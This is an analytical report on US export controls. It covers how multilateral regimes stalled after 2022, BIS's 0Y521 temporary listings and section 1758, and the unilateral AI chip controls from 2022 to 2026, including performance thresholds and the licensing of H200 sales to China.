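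The outcome of a proposal therefore did not depend only on whether it was a new control or a revision, and its subject seems to have mattered more. The failures are concentrated in fields where the United States and its allies were tightening their own controls on China, while members could still agree on submarine motors and on corrections to old entries. This pattern rests on a small number of known cases, and a full count of proposals would test it better. There were 105 proposals in 2022, but the chair's statement mentions only about a dozen subjects and does not give the number of rejections.

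Russia has no apparent reason to veto relaxations of existing controls, since they do it no harm and help manufacturers in many member states. The EU rule of November 2026 combined relaxed thresholds for industrial goods with chip controls that the EU had adopted on its own. If this pattern continues, the multilateral part of the Commerce Control List will gradually become more permissive for older technology, while new restrictions on quantum and chip technology will come mostly from outside Wassenaar.

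Talks on blocked proposals have also been useful. SIPRI observed in 2026 that Wassenaar had given governments a place to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing, and that the EU and individual states later adopted such controls on their own. A proposal that fails at the plenary can still leave many governments with a similar technical description, but without a commitment from all 42 members to apply it.

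### How the other regimes fared

The Australia Group is the closest comparison, because it also works by consensus but does not include Russia. At its 2022 plenary it strongly condemned Russia's actions in Ukraine, which the other three regimes could not have done. That year it also added four marine toxins to its lists and removed cholera toxin. In 2023 it added dipropylamine, a chemical weapons precursor, and set a minimum detection limit for its control on toxic gas monitors.

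Those changes are modest and no more numerous than Wassenaar's in the same years. Russia's absence has made the group's politics easier but has not led to many new controls. The comparison is also imperfect because the group deals with chemical and biological weapons, so its members have not had to decide whether to restrict the semiconductor industry's most valuable products. That decision might have divided them even without Russia.

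The Missile Technology Control Regime suffered more visible disruption, since Russia held its chair when the invasion began. Most members stopped working with the Russian chair on activities such as outreach, but Russia kept making official visits in the regime's name, starting with Belarus in the first days of March 2022. The members could not agree on a public statement in 2022 or 2023, and at the end of 2023 they appeared not to have agreed on the next chair. They did agree on a few editorial changes and clarifications to the regime's control list in 2022.

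Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group likewise failed to agree on public statements in both years. Brazil became chair of the group in July 2023 and of the Missile Technology Control Regime a few months later. Brockmann and Héau interpret this overlap as a sign that Russia would accept few states as chair. Wassenaar, which changes its chair every year, seems to have avoided this problem.

The nuclear group's technical work suffered less than its diplomacy. In 2023, while Russia was still a member, the group added controls connected with three new processes for producing heavy water, which some nuclear reactors use and which can help a country make plutonium for weapons. Kevin Wolf's view that only the Australia Group has made material additions in recent years may therefore be slightly too harsh, depending on what counts as material. All three regimes with Russian membership also issued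 revised lists in 2024. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), which explains changes to the EU control list, draws on a missile list from March 2024, a nuclear list from July and a Wassenaar list from December.

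## Listing an item before the regimes agree: the 0Y521 series and section 1758

A regime can take years to agree on a control, and until it does, exporters may be free to sell the item. BIS has two procedures for controlling an item before seeking agreement. The older one, the 0Y521 series, is a set of temporary entries that BIS created in 2012. The newer one is section 1758 of the 2018 Act, on emerging and foundational technologies. In both, the United States first imposes the control alone and is then expected to propose the item to a regime. The procedures differ most when the proposal fails, because a 0Y521 control expires unless BIS renews it, while a section 1758 control has no expiry date.

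### How the 0Y521 series works

The "Y" stands for the letter of a product group. The series consists of 0A521 and 0B521 for equipment, 0C521 for materials, 0D521 for software and 0E521 for technology. Creating temporary entries in all ten categories of the CCL instead would have required fifty new ECCNs. The Bureau of Industry and Security created the series in April 2012 with no items in it and compared it to an empty box. The bureau lists the items in a separate table, Supplement No. 5 to Part 774 of the EAR, which gives the date each classification ends.

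BIS modeled the series on the State Department's US Munitions List, which has a category for miscellaneous articles. It wanted an equivalent for items that its own list did not yet describe, typically emerging technologies, but with a time limit. The procedure runs as follows:

1. BIS identifies an item that no entry on the CCL or the Munitions List describes. Its technical advisory committees, which supply industry's views, review the draft description.
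2. The Commerce Department, with the concurrence of Defense and State, determines that the item provides "at least a significant military or intelligence advantage" to the United States, or that foreign policy reasons justify a control. The three departments decide at the same time whether to seek a multilateral control.
3. BIS publishes a final rule that adds the item to the table. From then on, exporters need a license for every destination except Canada.
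4. During the first year, the government tries to submit a proposal to the relevant regime, or decides that another ECCN or EAR99 would suit the item better.
5. If BIS has neither moved the item to another ECCN nor extended the classification after one year, the classification expires and the item becomes EAR99.
6. BIS may extend the classification twice, by a year each time, but only if the United States has submitted a proposal to a regime.
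7. Any extension beyond three years requires the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, to determine that it serves US national security or foreign policy interests.

BIS reviews license applications case by case and asks whether the export could upset a region's military balance, contrary to US foreign policy interests. The only license exception open to every item in the series is for shipments by or to US government agencies. BIS can add other exceptions for a particular item if Defense and State agree.

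The test leaves a lot to officials' judgment. One commenter on the draft rule called the word "advantage" too subjective. BIS accepted that the standard needed some interpretation but said it intended a fairly high threshold. The alternative ground, foreign policy, has no threshold. BIS refused a request to delete it, because every 0Y521 control begins as a unilateral foreign policy control. Exporters cannot appeal a listing through the normal process, because BIS regards it as a policy decision rather than a technical classification, but they can ask BIS to change the rule at any time.

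The 2011 proposal would have limited 0Y521 controls to a firm maximum of three years, which some commenters considered too long. BIS concluded that three years might occasionally be too short for a regime to reach agreement, so it let the Under Secretary extend controls beyond that. A 0Y521 control is therefore temporary by default but has no absolute time limit.

### The entries of 2013 to 2018

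The first items were biosensors. In March 2013, BIS's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013) listed systems that could detect six airborne agents, including anthrax, ricin and the plague bacterium, in three minutes or less. The description also required a built-in air collector, antibodies and bioluminescence, so it covered a narrow class of devices. Related software and technology went into 0D521 and 0E521.

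The United States proposed the biosensors to the Australia Group, which decided not to control them. BIS did not extend the listing or create a permanent entry, so the items became EAR99 on March 28, 2014, according to BIS's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2014). One commenter had warned of "chilling effects" on academic research and another thought the technology entry might be too broad, but the expiry made both complaints moot. The time limit worked as intended, because the US control ended within a year when other governments did not adopt it.

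In June 2013, BIS expanded the 0Y521 series to include software source code and technology for fly-by-wire systems, which control an aircraft through electronic signals instead of mechanical links. It did so in the rule that implemented Wassenaar's 2012 decisions, published in the Federal Register as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013). It is unclear how these entries ended. BIS may have removed them in November 2015, when it updated the older items in the series, and the software heading was empty by January 2020.

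That November 2015 rule, BIS's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations to Add XBS Epoxy System*, also listed a material, the XBS epoxy system, under 0C521. Manufacturers can use the epoxy to hide critical components from X-ray and terahertz microscopes, presumably to make the components harder to copy. The classification was due to end on November 16, 2016, and BIS did not extend it. It is unclear whether the United States ever proposed the epoxy to a regime.

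The only known success is the listing of lithium "targets", which operators place in a reactor to produce tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons. BIS listed the targets and related technology in August 2016, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the US proposal in June 2017. BIS's *Reclassification of Targets for the Production of Tritium* (2018) then moved the targets from unilateral control to a permanent multilateral entry, 1A231. The entry covers target assemblies that contain lithium enriched in the isotope lithium-6, together with specially designed components. The reasons for control changed from regional stability to nuclear nonproliferation and anti-terrorism.

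Even in this case, the control may have lapsed. BIS had to move the targets to another ECCN or extend the listing by August 2017, but it did not publish the permanent entry until April 5, 2018, and the table's amendment history shows no extension. On a plain reading of the 2012 rule, the targets were EAR99 for almost eight months, because a regime's agreement does not by itself prolong a US listing. However, BIS wrote in 2018 that the new entry would let it "continue to prevent exports" of the targets, so its officials may have believed that the temporary control was still in force.

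### The geospatial imagery software

The fifth and most recent listing was of AI software. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) placed it under 0D521 on January 6, 2020. The software trains a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI system widely used to recognize images, to find objects in pictures of the Earth's surface or in point clouds, which are sets of points with coordinates. To fall under the entry, a program had to do all of the following:

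- let the user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, through a graphical interface, to produce examples of what the network should and should not find
- adjust the positive examples to reduce differences in scale, color and rotation
- train the network on the examples
- use the trained network to find matching objects in other images

An intelligence agency could use such a program to search satellite pictures for a type of vehicle. Geospatial imagery also had uses for civilian developers, and Braverman and Wong (2020), in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology*, mention remote sensing and navigation for cars and drones. They also warn employers about "deemed exports". A company could need a license before giving a foreign employee access to the software, even inside the United States, unless the employee was Canadian or had a status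 such as permanent residence or asylum.

After the rule took effect, the Internet Association (2020), a trade group, objected that the entry covered widely available machine learning applications with no connection to national security, and could help foreign developers overtake American ones. The entry's four conditions did exclude some software, such as a general machine learning library with no interface for marking objects. But adjusting images and training a network on examples are routine in image recognition, so the description did little to separate a sensitive product from an ordinary one made for the same kind of picture.

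BIS had planned from the start to propose that Wassenaar control the software, and the United States did so within the first year. Wassenaar did not meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, so BIS's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) extended the listing to January 6, 2022. BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended it again, to January 6, 2023, citing members' limited discussions in 2021. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Again Renews Temporary Export Control Classification on AI Software* (2022) reported that BIS was preparing to make the classification permanent and would try again at the 2022 plenary.

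The chair's statement on that plenary announced no control on geospatial software. By then, the US listing was due to expire in five weeks, on January 6. Only the Under Secretary could extend it, and BIS would have had to publish the extension in the Federal Register. The table's amendment history shows no extension.

BIS does not appear to have explained why it let the control expire. Officials may have accepted the argument that similar tools were widely available, or they may have seen no prospect of agreement at Wassenaar. The pandemic clearly contributed, because it took up most of the three years the procedure allowed for negotiation. There is no public evidence that Russia blocked this particular proposal.

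### Expired items that remain in the table

The table can mislead exporters. In June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still listed the geospatial software with the date January 6, 2023, and the epoxy with November 16, 2016. The bureau's website has the same text. A reader who overlooked the dates could conclude that both items still need a license for every country except Canada.

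Entries left in the table after their dates have passed do not impose a license requirement. Under the 2012 rule, a classification that BIS neither extends nor replaces expires without further action, and the heading above the dates describes them as the dates when the items become EAR99. The table was last amended by the extension of January 6, 2022. BIS confirmed how expired entries work in the biosensor case, where the items stayed in the table for four months after their classification ended. When BIS removed them in August 2014, it explained that they had become EAR99 automatically in March and that the leftover text "imposes no license requirement" but might confuse readers.

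The 2018 remark about continuing to prevent exports of tritium targets is the only sign that BIS may have treated an expired listing as valid, and it is weaker evidence than the text of the rule and the direct statement of 2014. The epoxy therefore became EAR99 in November 2016, and the geospatial software did in January 2023. Exporters must still check whether another ECCN covers a particular program.

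| Items | Listed | Response of the regime | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosensors | March 2013 | Australia Group declined | EAR99 in March 2014 |
| Fly-by-wire source code and technology | June 2013 | Unclear | Unclear; no longer in the table by January 2020 |
| XBS epoxy | November 2015 | Unclear | EAR99 in November 2016 |
| Tritium targets | August 2016 | Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed in June 2017 | Permanent entry 1A231 in April 2018 |
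| Geospatial imagery software | January 2020 | Wassenaar did not adopt the proposal | EAR99 in January 2023 |

Only one of the five known groups of items is known to have led to a multilateral control. Russia, as a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, must have accepted that control. Five cases, one with an unknown outcome, are too few to calculate a success rate. BIS used the series sparingly, as it had promised in 2012, and has added nothing to it since January 2020.

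### How section 1758 works

Congress passed section 1758 in August 2018 as part of the Export Control Reform Act. The section requires a regular process through which several departments identify "emerging and foundational technologies" (U.S. Code, 2021). The Act defines neither term but requires that the technology be essential to US national security and not already be among certain "critical technologies" in the law on foreign investment.

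The President leads this process together with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. They draw on public and classified information, on reviews of foreign investments and on BIS's advisory committees. They must take three factors into account:

- how far other countries have developed the technology
- how a control might affect its development in the United States
- how effective a control would be in limiting its spread abroad

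Unlike the 0Y521 test, these factors require officials to consider whether a unilateral control would work and what its drawbacks would be. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes a similar assessment, in which its staff use intelligence and global trade data to examine how mature a technology is, whether the United States leads in it, who supplies it and whether buyers can get it elsewhere. The process must also include a public comment period.

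Once the departments have identified a technology, the Commerce Department must impose "appropriate controls". It can do so by publishing a rule or, as an interim step, by telling a particular company that it needs a license. The department chooses which destinations the controls cover, but it must generally require a license at least for countries under a US embargo or arms embargo, including China. It need not require one for certain ordinary business dealings, such as selling a finished product that a company generally offers to its customers or contributing to an industry standard.

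The Secretary of State must then propose that the relevant regimes add the technology to their lists. If a regime has not done so within three years of the proposal, the head of the responsible agency "may determine whether national security concerns warrant the continuation" of the unilateral control. Congress had not amended these provisions as of April 2026, according to the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*.

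That wording allows a review but does not clearly require one. The more natural reading is that the control stays until BIS removes it, because Congress did not provide for automatic expiry, though a company could argue that the control needs a positive decision to continue after three years. The Act also sets no deadline for the Secretary of State to submit the proposal. The three years start only on submission, so a delay at the State Department postpones the review.

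BIS has not always listed items first and proposed them to the regimes afterwards. Wassenaar had already agreed on the four technologies that BIS labeled as section 1758 technologies in 2022, but BIS cited the section in its September 2024 rule on quantum and semiconductor items without any regime decision.

BIS also applied the label to the geospatial software, though apparently not at first. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) observed that the original rule did not seem directly tied to the work on emerging technologies. Two years later, BIS called the software an emerging technology and said that controlling it was consistent with section 1758. The 0Y521 listing still expired in the first week of 2023. The statute's three-year period would have ended later that year, because the government had submitted its proposal during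 2020.

### The Act's preference for multilateral controls

The 2018 Act's statement of policy says that export controls "that are multilateral are most effective" and that the government should coordinate its controls with the regimes. It adds that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective" in keeping those items from users. Under the policy, the government should limit unilateral controls to protecting specific US national security and foreign policy interests.

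Congress thus discouraged unilateral controls without banning them. The reference to specific interests is broad enough to cover most controls an administration would want. The policy also calls for both preserving American military superiority and keeping American companies competitive, so an administration can defend a unilateral control on military grounds even if it makes those companies less competitive.

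Other provisions in the US Code give the preference some practical effect. The President must seek the cooperation of other governments in imposing consistent controls. The Commerce Department must have a process for assessing whether a comparable foreign item is available in large enough quantities to make a US control ineffective. It must also report to Congress every year on how consistent US controls are with those of other countries. None of these duties prevents BIS from listing an item unilaterally.

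### Rules without prior comment

Section 1762 of the 2018 Act lets BIS change the CCL without prior comment. It exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual 30-day wait before a final rule takes effect. The President must still notify one committee in each house of Congress, and explain why, before amending the EAR.

Before 2018, BIS could also issue rules without prior public comment, but it had to justify doing so in each rule. In the biosensor rule of March 2013, BIS relied on an exception for military and foreign affairs functions. It argued that a delay would let dangerous buyers obtain the items, and that advance notice might lead customers to order sooner. In the geospatial rule of January 2020, BIS simply cited section 1762. Both rules took effect on the day of publication and gave the public about two months to comment afterwards.

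The argument about early orders is strong for goods that a customer can stockpile, and even stronger for software and know-how, which a company can transfer in minutes. The disadvantage is that exporters must comply with a description before they can point out its faults. The advisory committees reduce this risk because they see drafts in advance. BIS has rejected a request to consult the affected companies individually because it said this would be unfair to everyone else.

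Section 1762 also removes the usual statutory basis for asking a court to review a rule, so an exporter who believes that BIS has ignored the policy on unilateral controls cannot rely on the Administrative Procedure Act to have a control set aside. Congress can supervise BIS through notifications and reports, but the preference for multilateral controls depends largely on the administration's restraint.

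Section 1758 requires a comment period for identifying technologies, and the exemption does not remove it. BIS therefore has less procedural freedom under section 1758 than when it adds an ordinary entry under its general powers.

### What happens when a regime does not act

*The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, by the law firm Akin Gump, says that section 1758 "essentially codifies" the 0Y521 process. That fairly describes the sequence, in which the government controls an item and then proposes it to a regime, but it is less accurate about what happens after a proposal fails.

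| | 0Y521 series | Section 1758 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Significant military or intelligence advantage, or foreign policy reasons | Essential to national security |
| Public comment | BIS may invite it | Part of the identification process |
| License requirement | Every country except Canada | Generally at least the countries under a US embargo |
| Proposal to a regime | Condition for the first two extensions | Duty of the Secretary of State, without a deadline |
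| If the regime does not act | Control expires after one to three years unless the Under Secretary extends it | Control continues, and the agency head may review it after three years |

Suppose BIS listed a new quantum device, the United States proposed it to Wassenaar, and Russia vetoed the proposal every year. The device would stay off the international list. Under 0Y521, the US control would also end after three years unless the Under Secretary extended it. Under section 1758, the US control would remain in place without further action by BIS.

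An expiry date forces officials to justify a control that other governments have declined to copy, which fits the Act's policy of limiting unilateral controls. But a proposal can also fail for reasons unrelated to the item, such as a pandemic or a war. Section 1758 keeps the control in place when that happens, though the control could then stay on the list after it has stopped being useful. The case for an expiry date has weakened since 2022, because a proposal's failure at Wassenaar may reflect Russia's position more than whether other governments want the control.

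### Why BIS did not use 0Y521 for AI chips

In October 2022, BIS controlled advanced AI chips through an ordinary entry, 3A090. The chips seem to fit the purpose of the 0Y521 series, because they were an emerging technology that BIS believed had military importance and that no regime had agreed to control. BIS does not appear to have explained why it chose an ordinary entry, so the reasons have to be inferred from the procedures.

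The expiry date is the most likely reason. A 0Y521 listing would have ended in October 2023 unless the United States had proposed the chips to a regime, in practice Wassenaar, where Russia had a veto. Even with two extensions, the listing would have needed the Under Secretary's decision by October 2025. BIS had already seen Wassenaar go almost three years without adopting the geospatial software control, and that listing was then three months from expiry. A permanent entry avoided both the deadline and the need to submit a proposal that Russia could block.

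The destinations may also have mattered. The October 2022 controls targeted China, whereas a 0Y521 listing would have required licenses for sales to Japan, Germany and Taiwan too. This is a weaker explanation, because BIS, with the agreement of Defense and State, could have written a license exception for allied countries.

There may also have been a legal obstacle. The series is open only to items not listed elsewhere on the CCL, and some advanced chips may already have fallen under entries that BIS maintained for anti-terrorism reasons. BIS could have rewritten those entries, but that would have defeated the purpose of a quick temporary listing.

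Finally, 0Y521 was no faster than a permanent entry, because after the 2018 Act BIS could issue one without prior comment and put it into effect immediately. In 2011, a commenter had suggested that BIS write a new ECCN whenever it knew enough about an item to describe it. BIS replied that a temporary listing would serve better and keep the CCL shorter, but it later followed the commenter's suggestion for AI chips.

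## The AI chip and computing entries the United States adopted alone

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced three CCL entries that no multilateral regime had agreed on. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips of the kind used to train and run AI models, 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain those chips, and 3B090 covered certain equipment for making advanced chips. BIS called the controls unilateral in the rule. Since then, without a vote by any other government, it has rewritten the chip thresholds, extended the license requirement worldwide, dropped that extension before exporters had to comply, and opened the way for sales to China in return for a share of the revenue.

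### What BIS added in October 2022

The stated reason for control was regional stability, and at first that reason required a license only for exports to China. Exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea also needed a license, for anti-terrorism reasons. The new entries did not require a license to ship the same chip to Germany, India or Brazil.

BIS reviewed most license applications for China under a presumption of denial, but it considered applications case by case if the chipmaking items were going to factories in China that belonged to American or allied companies. It expected about 1,600 extra license applications a year for chips and computers, and 50 for chipmaking tools.

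BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous weapons systems, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. It said it could not simply block dangerous buyers, because exporters often could not tell what a customer would do with an item. It attributed this to military-civil fusion, the US government's name for a Chinese policy of removing the barriers between the country's civilian and defense industries.

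BIS cited urgency to justify acting without a multilateral regime. It wrote that it had to address "immediate concerns" about China's intent and ability to use the items, and it promised to replace the unilateral controls if a regime adopted its own. It set no deadline for this and did not commit to proposing the items to any regime. BIS also cited urgency as its reason for not listing the chipmaking tools under section 1758, which requires a comment period.

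A year later, BIS defended its haste by saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Four years later, still no multilateral regime has adopted the chip controls. Russia's reported veto of Wassenaar controls on advanced computing circuits explains this better than urgency does.

A license requirement on American exports alone would have achieved little, because factories in Taiwan make most of these chips. BIS therefore wrote a new foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. It applied US law to foreign-made chips that met the 3A090 thresholds and were bound for China, if the chips were the product of certain US technology or software, or came from a plant whose main equipment was the product of such technology or software. The rule could reach chips made in Taiwan without Taiwan's consent because the chip industry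 relied on American tools and design software.

Entry 3B090 lasted only a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) moved the entry's contents into 3B001 and 3B002, which otherwise implement Wassenaar items. Those entries now combine paragraphs that 42 states agreed on with paragraphs that BIS wrote itself, and their numbering doesn't distinguish the two.

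### Why the older computer entry missed AI chips

The CCL already had an entry for powerful computers. Entry 4A003 implements a Wassenaar item and covers digital computers, along with assemblies that increase their performance, above a threshold of "Adjusted Peak Performance" (APP). To calculate APP, an exporter takes the peak rate *R* at which each processor performs arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long, in trillions of operations per second (teraflops). The exporter multiplies each rate by a weight *W* and adds up the results:

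APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, a narrowly defined class of chip found in some supercomputers, and 0.3 for all other processors. The control threshold was 29 weighted teraflops when BIS wrote 3A090 and has been 70 since March 2023.

Simulations of weather or nuclear explosions use 64-bit arithmetic because small rounding errors can build up over many steps. Neural networks work with much less precise numbers, so AI chips do most of their arithmetic at 16 bits or fewer. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, so designers can fit far more operations into the same chip, but APP counts none of these operations.

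Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, for example, performs up to 19.5 teraflops at 64 bits and 312 teraflops at 16 bits, according to the company's data sheet. Only the 64-bit figure counts toward APP. Multiplied by a weight of 0.3, it gives about 5.9 weighted teraflops, a twelfth of today's threshold.

The old entry covers some AI machines because it adds up the performance of processors that work together. A server with eight A100s would score about 47, which is above the 2022 threshold but below the current one. A server with eight of Nvidia's later H100 chips would score about 161, above both thresholds. But the score is based on 64-bit performance, which AI developers hardly use, so a manufacturer can lower it by removing most of a chip's 64-bit circuits and leave the chip just as useful for AI.

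### The new measures: TPP and performance density

The first version of 3A090 covered a chip only if its processing rate multiplied by the bit length of the operations was at least 4,800 and it exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 reaches 4,992 on the first measure and exactly 600 on the second, so BIS evidently set the limits with that chip in mind.

Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's processing power but fell outside the entry because its data link ran at only 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the data link condition and rewrote the thresholds, after working extensively with its industry advisory committees. The revised entry took effect on November 17 and uses two measures.

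Total Processing Performance (TPP) is calculated from the rate at which a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third, the basic step in a neural network:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of these multiply-and-add steps in trillions per second. The industry usually counts each step as two operations, hence the factor of 2, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure in a manufacturer's data sheet. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter numbers. The H100, for example, runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and its TPP is the same either way.

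Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area", the area in square millimeters of the chip's logic circuits that are made with modern three-dimensional transistors. Without this second measure, a buyer could avoid the TPP limit by linking many small chips that each fall below it.

The entry's two chip paragraphs combine the measures as follows:

- **3A090.a** covers a chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.
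- **3A090.b** covers a chip with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centers is exempt unless its TPP reaches 4,800. This spares most gaming chips.

The table applies the old and new measures to three Nvidia chips. The A100 and H100 figures come from Nvidia's data sheets for the most powerful versions. The entry disregards the higher rates that Nvidia advertises for "sparse" data, so the table leaves them out. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. Its figures come from trade press reports, and its die area is based on the assumption that it uses the same silicon as the H100.

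| | A100 | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit peak (teraflops) | 19.5 | 67 | 1 |
| APP at a weight of 0.3 | 5.9 | 20.1 | 0.3 |
| 16-bit peak (teraflops) | 312 | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | 4,992 | about 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Die area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Above the 4A003 threshold of 70? | No | No | No |
| Covered by 3A090 in 2022? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Covered by 3A090 since 2023? | Yes, .a | Yes, .a | No |

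None of the three chips reaches 70 on its own, even with a weight of 0.9, which would put the H100 at about 60. Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain an A100 or H100, but not those built around the H20.

The H20's TPP is 32 points below the level at which 3A090.b would apply to it, and its density is just under the other limit of 3.2. Nvidia almost certainly designed it to stay below these limits. The chip falls under 3A991, a lower tier of the list that BIS maintains for anti-terrorism reasons and that does not by itself require a license for China. The H20 also shows how poorly APP tracks AI performance, since it has nearly half the A100's TPP but about a twentieth of its APP.

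Nvidia's H20 was below the thresholds, but in April 2025 the company disclosed that the government had told it to obtain a license to sell the chip to China. BIS can impose such a requirement by letter without changing the CCL. The government cleared the chip for sale to China again a few months later.

### The worldwide framework of 2025 and its withdrawal

The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to many more countries. BIS groups countries by the concerns they raise, and the rule covered three groups that include China, Russia and most of the Middle East, but left out close partners. It also covered companies elsewhere if they or their ultimate parent had headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, so a Chinese firm could not avoid the control by buying through a European subsidiary. BIS said it would presume approval for most of the added countries.

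Commenting on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared concerns about unilateral controls that create an "unlevel playing field" and would keep the controls as focused as it could. It addressed the complaint mostly by clarifying which products the controls covered, while adding countries to the list.

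The Bureau of Industry and Security expanded the controls twice more before President Biden left office. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips rely on, as paragraph 3A090.c in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2025, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it told chip factories to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a unless they could show otherwise.

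The most ambitious step, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), came the same month. It required a license to send the most powerful chips to any country. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes three tiers of destination. Exports to a small group of low-risk countries remained largely unrestricted, exports to about 25 embargoed countries were effectively prohibited, and all other countries could receive chips up to a limit. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the framework set national quotas for some of the data center operators that BIS approved in advance. It also applied the foreign direct product rule for chips worldwide.

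The framework also created entry 4E091, the first US export control on model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training that determine how it behaves. The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. A company could have needed a license to copy covered weights to a server abroad. No multilateral regime had a comparable item, and BIS was proposing to control a new kind of export worldwide by itself.

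Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the main requirements. On May 13, the new administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it in the meantime. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance* (Swanson, 2025) reports that BIS gave three reasons: the burden on industry, the harm to American innovation, and tension with partners that the framework had relegated to "second-tier" status. The last reason is an unusual official admission that a unilateral control had damaged relations with friendly governments.

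BIS left the framework in its regulations for another 18 months. Exporters knew the worldwide license requirement was not in use, but the regulations still contained it, along with some provisions that codified earlier guidance. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that it was unclear whether those provisions remained valid.

The Commerce Department meanwhile worked on a replacement. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, a draft that the department sent to other agencies in February 2026 would have tied the conditions to the size of the purchase. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval. An operator with 200,000 or more in one country would have needed talks between governments and had to invest in US AI infrastructure. The department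 withdrew the draft in March, and a US official described it as preliminary. But licenses for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had reportedly carried a similar condition, that buyers invest a dollar in the United States for each dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home.

### Licensing the H200 for China

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China and that the US government would receive 25 percent of the sales. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same processing power, and its TPP is more than three times the 3A090.a threshold. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) put it roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best products.

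BIS did not have to change the entry to allow these sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on January 15, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. These include the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The chips still need a license, and the Federal Register text sets conditions for approval:

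- The exporter must show that American customers will not face delays and that the order will not divert factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.
- Chips must undergo testing in the United States before export.

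The government collects its share through a 25 percent tariff on eligible chips that enter the United States before going on to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The reason for this arrangement is probably legal, since the 2018 Act prohibits fees for license applications and the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports. An import tariff avoids both prohibitions, provided that the chips pass through US territory.

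Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported in May 2026 that the Chinese government was worried that chips routed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities. It was also encouraging companies to use domestic processors. The United States had by then approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none.

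In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Deliveries under Chinese import licenses began in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Three people told The Information that Kessler had been pressing BIS staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

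Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If the tariff applied to all of these sales, the US government would receive about $600 million. In November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these shipments. At the time, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. The United States could relax its control without consulting its allies, but the sales still depended on China.

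### The rules in force in December 2026

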